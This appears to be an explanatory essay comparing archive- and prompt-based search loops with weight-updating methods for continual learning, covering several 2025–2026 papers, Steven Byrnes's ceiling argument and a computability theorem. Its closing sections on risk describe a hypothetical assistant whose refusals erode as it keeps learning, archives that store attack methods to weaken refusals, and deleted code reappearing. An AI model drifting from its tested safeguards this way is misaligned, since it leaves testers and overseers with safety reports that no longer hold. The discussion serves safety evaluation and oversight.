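A search loop usually faces one fixed problem, whereas an assistant at work meets new kinds of tasks and facts that go out of date. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested eight ways of adapting the small model Qwen3-8B to such changes. Two of them, GEPA and ACE, leave the weights frozen. GEPA rewrites the model's standing instructions, tests the rewrites on a small batch of tasks and keeps the best, so it is a generate-and-select system whose candidates are prompts. ACE maintains a written playbook by adding, keeping and dropping entries. The other methods train the model or compress material into a form that the model can load.

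The researchers tested each method on every task after every stage. If R(i, k) is the accuracy on task k after stage i, and K is the last stage, then R(K, k) − R(k, k) measures how much of task k survived the later stages, which roughly corresponds to retention. R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k) measures how much the earlier stages helped with task k before the model practised it, which roughly corresponds to carry-over.

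In the first experiment, the model practised using software tools, then answering questions about company finances, then answering questions about biology. GEPA raised performance on the finance questions by almost 40% during the finance stage, but nearly all of that gain was lost during the biology stage. ACE showed a similar pattern. Only a form of self-distillation finished at or above its starting level on all three subjects. In this method, the model trains on new tasks while its previous version acts as a teacher and keeps it close to its old behaviour.

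Some of this forgetting may reflect wrong answer formats more than lost knowledge. Each subject required a different format, and a correct answer in the wrong format scored zero, so instructions tuned for biology could ruin the finance score even if the model's financial knowledge was intact. GEPA also passed on only its latest prompt. Because the weights never changed, a system that had archived the finance prompt could have restored it and recovered the earlier performance, provided it could recognise a finance question. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) proposes a related safeguard for frozen models, which is to accept a change to the surrounding software (the "harness", or scaffold) only after checking that previously reliable behaviour still works.

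The second experiment used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. GEPA picked up the changed facts best, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation's score on the unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. But many of the "changes" were only new formatting or rearranged lists. When Harrington and colleagues removed these and gave partial credit, self-distillation no longer lowered the score on unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the changed ones either. Two methods based on reinforcement learning did learn some of the changed facts, reaching about 0.22 on the last set of changes, one of them up from 0.17.

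Prompt methods also did badly at predicting from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise. GEPA and ACE got worse at predicting future years, and so did GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning. Ordinary fine-tuning stayed near 50%. Self-distillation reached about 62% on future years, but with 50 test reports per year, chance alone would move a yearly score by about seven percentage points.

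In the last experiment, which was the closest to office work, an agent had to carry out a chain of steps in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. On three-step chains, an ACE playbook raised the success rate of a frozen 32-billion-weight model from 32.4% to 46.5%, and fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised the 8-billion-weight model's rate from zero to 40.0%. Both methods helped at every chain length, up to ten steps.

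Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompt-based methods alone are insufficient in most of these settings. The results support that conclusion for Qwen3-8B, a small model that has to write, read and apply its own instructions, but larger models may make better use of a playbook. The results don't establish that updating the weights is sufficient, since each kind of training also failed in at least one setting.

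### Learning from a few games

*EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite ranking in a setting with very little experience. An agent plays the same text adventure several times in a row, trying to score higher each time. After each game, a second model reads the whole transcript and proposes new versions of the agent's configuration, which consists of its instructions, a memory of moves that worked or failed, settings such as how random its choices are, and routines for consulting the memory. A selection rule then chooses between the old configuration and the new ones by their average scores, plus a bonus for versions the agent has rarely tried. It can go back to the old configuration if a new one scores poorly.

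He et al. measured the points earned across all games as a share of the maximum possible. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, EvoTest averaged 0.47 over six adventures, while an agent that never adapted scored 0.11. An agent trained by reinforcement learning after each game scored 0.30, but it used a different model, Qwen3-32B, so EvoTest's reported 57% advantage over it partly reflects the choice of model.

The paper also includes a fairer comparison on three adventures, with Qwen3-32B in every role.

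| Method | Detective | Zork1 | Balances | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning after each game | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Reinforcement learning after each game | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| EvoTest | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

EvoTest's advantage shrinks, with an average of 0.35 against 0.31, and depends on *Detective*. On each of the other two adventures, one of the training methods did slightly better. Replacing the model that edits the configuration with OpenAI's o3 raised EvoTest's average to 0.40, though this meant using a stronger model. An EvoTest update took 20 to 30 seconds, compared with 5 to 10 minutes of training on four H100 processors.

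Selection contributed a lot to performance. When He and colleagues replaced the selection rule with one that chose the highest-scoring configuration, the score on *Detective* with Gemini fell from 0.94 to 0.68. The agent sometimes stuck with a configuration that had succeeded once by luck and then kept failing. Removing the memory instead lowered the score to 0.82, and removing the rewriting of instructions lowered it to 0.52.

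The two approaches learned from different information. EvoTest's editor could read that the agent had repeatedly walked into the same wall and write a rule against it. Reinforcement learning received only points, and most moves earn none, so one playthrough gives it very little to learn from. TTT-Discover, by contrast, could compare 512 scored attempts at every step. Written lessons may suit tasks with a few experiences described in detail, while training may suit tasks with thousands of precisely scored attempts.

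*Continual-ARC* (2026), however, compared scaffold-based and weight-based learners on abstract puzzles, with only 200 examples to learn from, and found that only weight training let the model solve new tasks. The training method, DAgger, needed a stronger teacher model whose reasoning the student could see. This gave the student far more information per example than a bare score would, so the result fits the idea that the kind of feedback matters as well as the number of attempts. Most of the runs used fairly small models. The scaffold learners memorised much more after an expert gave them simple advice on what to store, which suggests that they had enough storage but were poor at selecting what to put in it.

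### Systems that change both

A system can use both an archive and training, as TTT-Discover does. *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes Guidance-TTT, which also combines them but divides the work between two models. A small model, usually with 8 billion weights, reads summaries of a stored solution and suggests a change in ordinary language. A much stronger frozen model, GLM-5.2, then writes the full program. After the evaluator scores the program, the system trains only the small model. Guidance-TTT therefore accumulates experience both as programs in the archive and in the small model's weights.

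One reason for this division is that training a large model takes a great deal of memory. Another is that a single score doesn't show whether a program failed because of a bad idea or bad code. One comparison used gpt-oss-120b as the programmer on a task of packing irregular pieces into a rectangle as tightly as possible, scored from 0 to 100. Training only the small adviser cost about 58% less than training gpt-oss-120b directly and gave almost the same score, 83.19 instead of 83.72.

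The next table compares systems on that packing task and on writing a fast solver for the lasso, a statistical method. Higher scores are better on both tasks.

| System | What changes | Packing | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance-TTT | Archive and weights of the 8B adviser | 91.89 | 0.1739 |
| TTT-Discover with gpt-oss-120b | Archive and weights of the programmer | 83.72 | 0.1368 |
| OpenEvolve with GLM-5.2 | Archive only | 78.36 | 0.1402 |
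| CORAL with GLM-5.2 | Shared memory only | 83.80 | not reported |

The best human result on the packing task was 89.10. Guidance-TTT's lead over the frozen systems can't be attributed to training alone, because it made 3,840 attempts while OpenEvolve ran for 500 iterations. The other rows show how much results depend on the choice of model. CORAL, which lets several frozen agents share what they find, matched TTT-Discover on the packing task, and OpenEvolve narrowly beat TTT-Discover on the lasso. Both used a different model from TTT-Discover's, so a team that can train only a weaker model may do just as well with a stronger frozen one.

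*HERD* (2026) applies the same idea to a long stream of tasks. It argues that continual learning still needs weight updates, but not for every example. Over 25 stages, its system revises the scaffold around the model and distils what it has learned into the weights. This reduces forgetting but doesn't eliminate it. In such a design, storing recent experience as text takes little compute, and anyone can inspect or delete that experience before training makes it harder to remove.

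### Updates that bring no improvement

People who deny that frozen systems learn tend to treat a change in the weights as the mark of real learning. In *Selection Is Not Learning*, Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) examined such changes one at a time in language models that write their own practice problems, choose the ones that look neither too easy nor too hard, and train on them. "Selection" in the title refers to this choice of problems, not to a choice among candidate solutions.

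The paper on one such system, Skill Self-Play, measured 96 updates on problems with verified answers. Sixty of them did not raise the probability the model assigned to the correct answers, though this probability can change without changing the number of questions the model gets right. The system kept all 60 updates anyway, and each became the starting point for the next round. Of the four tests, these updates passed retention, because they changed the model permanently, but failed benefit.

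Yang and colleagues prove that a model's behaviour before an update can't always show whether the update will help, because two models that behave identically can respond to the same training in opposite ways. They therefore test the updated model on fresh questions and keep it only if it beats the old one, the same rule that many search loops apply to programs. In three self-training systems, this test reduced the share of accepted updates that did harm from 47–77% to 13–16%.

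Even good training material can make a model worse. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on 64 stored solutions. On average, the models gained 2.1 percentage points from questions they newly got right and lost 2.6 from questions they had previously answered correctly. One model correctly gave 2 as the remainder when 2¹⁰⁰ is divided by 7 before the training, but answered 4 afterwards. Another method used the same 64 solutions to correct only the model's mistakes, and trained it to keep its existing behaviour on what it got right. That method produced a net gain of 1.4 points.

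The researchers also stored worked solutions from models that they later rejected. Training on 64 solutions from the current round alone gave a gain of 0.39 points. With the total still fixed at 64, including solutions from earlier rounds whose models they had kept raised the gain to 0.73, and also including solutions from rejected models raised it to 1.39. Ten of the models that supplied solutions were weaker than the current model, and solutions from eight of them still improved it. These results show that a system can discard a set of weights and keep useful solutions they produced, because the solutions are stored separately. They aren't evidence that a frozen model would have benefited, since the solutions helped only after a model was trained on them.

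## Whether a frozen model sets a ceiling, and what that means for risk

Stored solutions are useful only to a system that can build on them. Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher whose definition of learning is stricter than the four tests, thinks a model with fixed weights can build on stored material only up to a point. If he is right, there is a limit to what a search loop around a frozen model can achieve, however large its archive grows.

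### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes starts from what he calls "real" continual learning. His examples are the deep Q network, a 2013 system that learned Atari games by playing them, AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, and the human brain over a lifetime. Each keeps changing its parameters and gets more competent the longer it runs. Such a learner can start from nothing and reach expert level because each new idea helps it form the next. It can also discover things nobody has shown it. Byrnes thinks AI discussions often reduce this to keeping track of information, which makes longer contexts or better notes look like a solution. He points out that no set of notes would spare a 15-year-old the 20 years it takes to become a world expert.

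Byrnes's next premise is that a frozen model can't work fluently with a body of concepts that appears only in its context. To test this, he proposes training a model on data with every trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, removed, and then putting linear algebra textbooks into its context. He predicts that the model would fail at tricky questions the books don't answer directly, and that it couldn't develop the subject further.

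Byrnes bases this prediction on the way a model generates text, one token at a time, with a single pass through a fixed stack of layers for each token. Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication first, so the layers would have to build up these ideas in order, and he expects the model to run out of layers before it reaches the advanced ideas. Concepts from training don't cause this problem because the weights already encode them.

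Suppose a model can work out four unfamiliar ideas in succession during one pass, but a problem depends on a chain of ten. The model fails however many passes it makes, because all ten ideas are unfamiliar every time. A student who masters one idea a week can solve the problem after ten weeks. Byrnes adds that notes wouldn't help the model, because they would join the textbooks in the context and the next pass would have to make sense of both from scratch.

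A model might overcome this if it learned during training how to learn from its context. Byrnes imagines a language-model-style network whose weights are frozen after it watches a deep Q network improve at the game Breakout over a million steps. He thinks it could copy the play it had seen but wouldn't keep improving over the next ten million moves, because it would have to simulate millions of weight updates without changing its own weights. He accepts that models can imitate a few such updates. Commenters offered published experiments as counterexamples, and Byrnes replied that none showed the imitator finding a better strategy than any it had watched.

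Byrnes's conclusion is about what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects that human geniuses sealed in a virtual world for 100 years would come out with new sciences and new schools of philosophy. He thinks frozen language models would not, even with enormous contexts, though he allows that they might match what the humans could do in the first minute.

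### What Byrnes leaves open

Byrnes says he isn't concluding that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence. He also sets aside whether developers could turn the later stages of training into real continual learning. He believes they can't, though a commenter on Astral Codex Ten who quotes this remark is unsure why. Asked whether a model with a growing database learns continually, he says that it doesn't in his sense, and that people may call it what they like. His argument is therefore compatible with a search loop that passes the tests of retention, benefit and even carry-over, and mainly counts against compounding without limit.

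Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, as Byrnes acknowledges. His indirect evidence is that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and that models struggle with unusual private codebases with many interdependent parts. Both observations fit his view, but they also fit the weaker claim that models use unfamiliar concepts less efficiently than familiar ones.

One commenter agreed that current models would fail the experiment but doubted that the number of layers sets a permanent limit. A model can put the result of a full pass into words, and its lowest layers can then read those words at the start of the next pass. With enough training, it might learn to write explanations that suit its own lower layers, notice when one doesn't work and try another. Byrnes replied that good textbooks already contain such explanations, and doubted that any text could explain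 eigenvectors in one pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra. The number of layers therefore doesn't settle the dispute, which depends on whether a short enough explanation exists for each new idea and whether the model can find it.

### Tools and chains of small steps

An archive can also hold programs that work even if the model doesn't understand them. Byrnes compares a frozen model facing a new science to Grog, a man from 30,000 BC who is given 1,000 textbooks and asked to invent a cheaper laser scanner. Grog can't understand a sentence of the textbooks. But if he had a working scanner and a meter for its accuracy, he could try different settings and keep the best. In a search loop, a stored program is like the scanner and the evaluator is like the meter. The program can carry out millions of steps in sequence, and the model only needs to know its inputs and outputs.

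This weakens the argument from layers but doesn't defeat it. Grog could tune the scanner, and perhaps combine it with other devices, but he couldn't redesign the laser. Similarly, a model can call a program it doesn't understand, but improving the program's internals usually takes some understanding of how they work.

The archive also lets a loop reach programs that a single call would almost never produce. Suppose an excellent program differs from the starting one by six edits, and the model has a 1% chance per call of making each edit once the previous ones are in place. If the chances are independent, it makes all six in one call with probability 0.01⁶, or once in a trillion calls. If the evaluator rewards each edit and the archive stores each improved program, the loop needs about 600 calls on average.

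If the fourth edit depends on an idea that the model can't form from any context, the loop stops after three edits unless there is another route. Byrnes in effect claims that new sciences contain many such steps. A defender of frozen systems has to claim that most large ideas break down into small steps, that the model can take each one, and that the evaluator can recognise each one as progress. This is plausible for speeding up computer code, where each saving shows up in the running time. It is less plausible for a new branch of mathematics, where an idea may have no measurable value until much of the theory exists.

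### Science grew while human genes stayed nearly the same

Human culture seems to be a counterexample. Today's scientists have nearly the same genes as people who lived before writing, yet science has grown enormously because each generation adds to a shared record. If genes correspond to weights and libraries to the archive, a fixed learner with a growing record has already done what Byrnes says a frozen model can't.

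But genes are the wrong counterpart for weights, since each scientist's brain also changes.

| Human science | Changes over a century? | Search loop | Changes during a run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes, which shape how brains learn | Hardly | Network design and training method | No |
| Connections in each scientist's brain | Yes | Weights | No |
| Books, instruments and methods | Yes | Archive | Yes |

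A physics student studies for years, which changes the connections in her brain, before she can add to the record. Byrnes remarks that owning a library of unread mathematics textbooks doesn't make someone a mathematician. In *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, he describes humanity as 8 billion copies of basically one brain design, any of which can work out how to do industrial design if it wants to. Each copy can learn even though the brain design they share stays the same.

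So the history of science shows that a shared record greatly extends what individual learners can achieve, but not that a record is enough when its readers can't learn. Frozen models are more like scientists who form no lasting memories after their doctorates and rely on notebooks. Such scientists could still make many discoveries with the concepts they had and leave behind better instruments. But if a new theory took years to absorb, only the next class of students could learn it.

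In AI, the next model is like the next class of students, because it is trained on what earlier systems discovered. Byrnes counts repeating this training as real continual learning, because it changes the weights, but he doubts that language models could teach themselves new concepts this way without outside help. When a commenter pointed to a promising new system for mathematical proof, Byrnes replied that it relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics long before such programs existed. A loop built around a frozen model depends on its evaluator at least as much as that system depends on Lean, because the loop keeps or discards results based on the evaluator's judgments.

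The analogy also leaves out the concepts a frozen model gained in pretraining, which come from more fields than any person could study. The ceiling would therefore matter only for ideas that came after its training or were missing from its training data. One commenter suggests that the concepts from pretraining may be enough to automate AI research, because so many useful improvements in that field require no new ones.

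### What the computability theorem rules out

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* seems to prove that there is a ceiling. It represents everything an agent can consult by a source of answers to yes-or-no questions, called the resource A. It defines C(A) as the set of all yes-or-no tasks that some program with access to A could decide, given unlimited time and memory.

The agent may rewrite its solver, its archive, its evaluator and its procedure for improving itself. The theorem states that if a program with access to A can carry out each of these changes, any task that the whole evolving agent decides belongs to C(A). In the proof, one fixed program stores the agent's complete state as data and simulates the changes one after another. That program gives the same answers as the agent, so a program with access to A can decide any task that the agent can.

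So the agent can never determine which programs with access to A eventually stop and which run forever, however much it revises itself. This is a version of Alan Turing's halting problem.

This ceiling is extremely high in practice. C(A) includes every task that an ordinary computer could finish in any amount of time, even if A contains nothing. The paper's example is an agent that stores the answers to more and more questions in a table. It answers an ever larger range of questions quickly, and so becomes more useful without limit, but never leaves C(A).

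The theorem's limit also applies to systems that update their weights, because the state that the agent may revise can include a neural network's weights and the code that trains it. TTT-Discover is therefore subject to the same limit as AlphaEvolve. A fixed set of training results can't take a system beyond C(A) either, because a programmer could write those results into an ordinary program. The theorem therefore can't support Byrnes's contrast between systems that update their weights and systems that don't. His argument is about what a model can do with realistic resources, and the theorem ignores time and memory.

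The paper also cites theoretical results in the opposite direction. Work by Dale Schuurmans and others shows that a language model with unlimited external memory can imitate any computer, provided it applies an encoded set of rules without error. The result doesn't hold for every model on the market. Byrnes accepts that a model could in principle carry out any calculation by following rules it doesn't understand, but he considers this an unrealistic way to do science.

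An experiment in the paper shows how much performance can vary below the ceiling. A simulated learner identified a hidden rule by asking a teacher questions, and the test measured how many answers it could be sure of along the way. Halfway through, the common kinds of input changed. After that, the learner was sure of 9% of answers on average with a fixed list of questions and 50% with a list it kept revising. A simple fixed rule that always picked the most informative question for the current sample reached 53% and examined one sixty-fifth as many inputs.

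### Information from outside

If the agent can also consult E, a source of answers outside A, the limit becomes C(A ⊕ E), which covers everything a program could decide with access to both. An agent that passes questions on to E can gain abilities without any change to its code. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* applies this to the Darwin Gödel Machine and observes that a frozen model doesn't guarantee fixed resources, because the environment may supply new information.

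A simpler result in the paper doesn't depend on computability. If two situations look identical to a system but require different answers, no amount of reasoning or self-revision can make it right in both. Suppose a customer has privately chosen one of two designs. A sealed system can work out the consequences of each, but it can't determine which one she chose without outside information. A single message is enough, and the system can then store the answer.

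Neither the humans nor the models in Byrnes's sealed data centre could therefore discover facts that require a new observation of the outside world. The humans' advantage would have to come from better reasoning. Actual search loops aren't sealed in this way. An evaluator that times a program on a real chip or runs a chemical experiment adds new facts with every score. Checking a mathematical construction gives the system only what it could have calculated itself, though this may save a lot of work.

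### Whether AI that can't learn on the job is less dangerous

Some people find the limits of current models reassuring. They reason that a worker who never learns from experience can't take over a complicated job, let alone run a long campaign against human opponents, so dangerous AI would need an invention that doesn't exist yet. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever shares Dwarkesh Patel's view that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck. Their view concerns how useful AI can be and doesn't imply that it is safe.

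If a system learns, its abilities can change after its release, contrary to one premise of the reassuring argument. A-Evolve's store of tools and notes doubled Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate on new tasks in the same benchmark, with no change to the model. An archive also preserves plans and useful tricks after the context is gone, and its owner can copy it to thousands of instances at once, so the premise that nothing survives from one session to the next is false too. Anyone with access to a model and a suitable evaluator can run a search loop to make the model more capable. The argument tends to assume that only the developer can do this, which would give regulators a small number of companies to watch.

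There is also little reason to think the missing invention must be far off. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* assumes for the sake of argument that language models need a new paradigm and considers how new it would have to be. Its list of landmarks includes modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. The gaps between them are seven, five and two years. Four dates are too few for a forecast, but they don't suggest that the next landmark must be decades away.

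Companies have also begun to sell training based on a model's use. According to Inc. Russia, the start-up Trajectory lets customers connect an open model to their own applications, collect data on how well it performs and retrain it automatically. Its clients include the legal AI company Harvey, which uses the platform to teach models the details of contract analysis. Weights therefore no longer always stay frozen between a developer's releases, though this training doesn't meet Byrnes's standard for new concepts.

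Other parts of the reassuring argument still hold. A loop improves only at what its evaluator can measure, and many dangerous projects have no quick and reliable evaluator. Software that breaks into a computer either works or doesn't, and an attacker can test it thousands of times on a private copy. Nobody can attempt a coup thousands of times to find out what works, and a simulation would be only as accurate as its assumptions about people. So an archive should increase the risk much more in areas like hacking than in areas like politics.

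The money and time needed for testing also limit these loops, especially where each test needs a laboratory or weeks of waiting. This limit is weak for software, since some of the searches described earlier cost $20 per problem. Most archives also help with only one problem or one family of tasks, so a loop that has learned to attack one kind of system may gain little elsewhere. The improvers that *Hyperagents* transferred to a new subject are a partial exception, and stronger results of that kind would make this limit less reassuring.

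Even if Byrnes's argument is entirely correct, it offers limited comfort. A frozen model may already have learned enough in training to do serious harm without forming any new concepts. The ceiling would also only postpone the dangers Byrnes worries about most, because he expects somebody to eventually invent an algorithm for real continual learning. He thinks copies of a single such AI could then learn any job for themselves, with no engineers to adapt them to each one.

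Fixed weights may make a model safer by preserving the behavior it learned in training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a model's refusals of harmful requests depend on the same weights as its other abilities, so continued training could gradually overwrite them. An archive can't change the weights, but it can supply instructions or tools that make the refusals less effective.

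### Testing a system that has an archive

Safety testing usually relies on the model staying the same after the test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how that condition could fail for an imaginary coding assistant whose weights keep changing. The assistant learns about attack methods from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It also learns that most users who object to a refusal are legitimate, so it refuses less often. After six months, the assistant has changed so much that the original safety report no longer describes it.

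The essay's warning should also cover some uses of memory and document retrieval, which it excludes because they leave the weights unchanged. A frozen assistant could save the same attack methods in its archive, along with a note that people who object are usually professionals, and both would affect later answers. The system would then behave differently, even though its model would be identical to the one the testers examined.

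A test of the bare model can therefore badly underestimate what users will be able to do. For example, a tester who used only the Darwin Gödel Machine's original scaffold would have missed the large gain from the evolved one and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's advantage over the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A safer evaluation would run a search loop, with a budget similar to what a determined user could afford, and test the model with the resulting archive. Testers should repeat this when either the model or the archive changes substantially, because each affects what the other can do.

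Repeated checks require many tests. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* includes a calculation for a simulated learner that applies to any series of independent pass-or-fail tests. If a system fails on more than 2% of requests, its chance of passing 252 random tests in a row is at most 0.98²⁵², or about 0.6%. A tester can therefore check the system up to eight times, with 252 new tests each time, and keep the overall chance of wrongly approving it below 5%. To rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence, each check would need about 51,000 tests. The tests must resemble real use, and each result applies only to the archive as it was during that check.

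Archives have an important advantage over weights because people can read them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares removing harmful patterns from weights to brain surgery and says nobody knows how to do it reliably, whereas anyone can delete a harmful document. It suggests safeguards for models that keep learning, including a log of every update and a limit on how far the system may drift before a new evaluation. Both are easier to apply to an archive. The software can record each entry's date and origin, and testers can compare two versions line by line, restore an earlier one, or remove a single entry and rerun the tests.

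People can read an archive without understanding it. A long run can produce far more programs than a team could review by hand. A program may look harmless alone and be dangerous only in combination with others. Reviewers can use software to search for known problems, but they may miss a method nobody has seen before.

Deletion can fail too. Pelleriti and colleagues found that search loops often restore code that an earlier edit removed. Removing a dangerous program from an archive may achieve little if its descendants contain the same code, or if the model can easily write it again. A reviewer would have to trace and remove the descendants, then run the loop to see whether the program came back. Other people may also have copied the archive. And if a developer has already used the archive to train the next model, deleting the files won't remove what that model learned from them.
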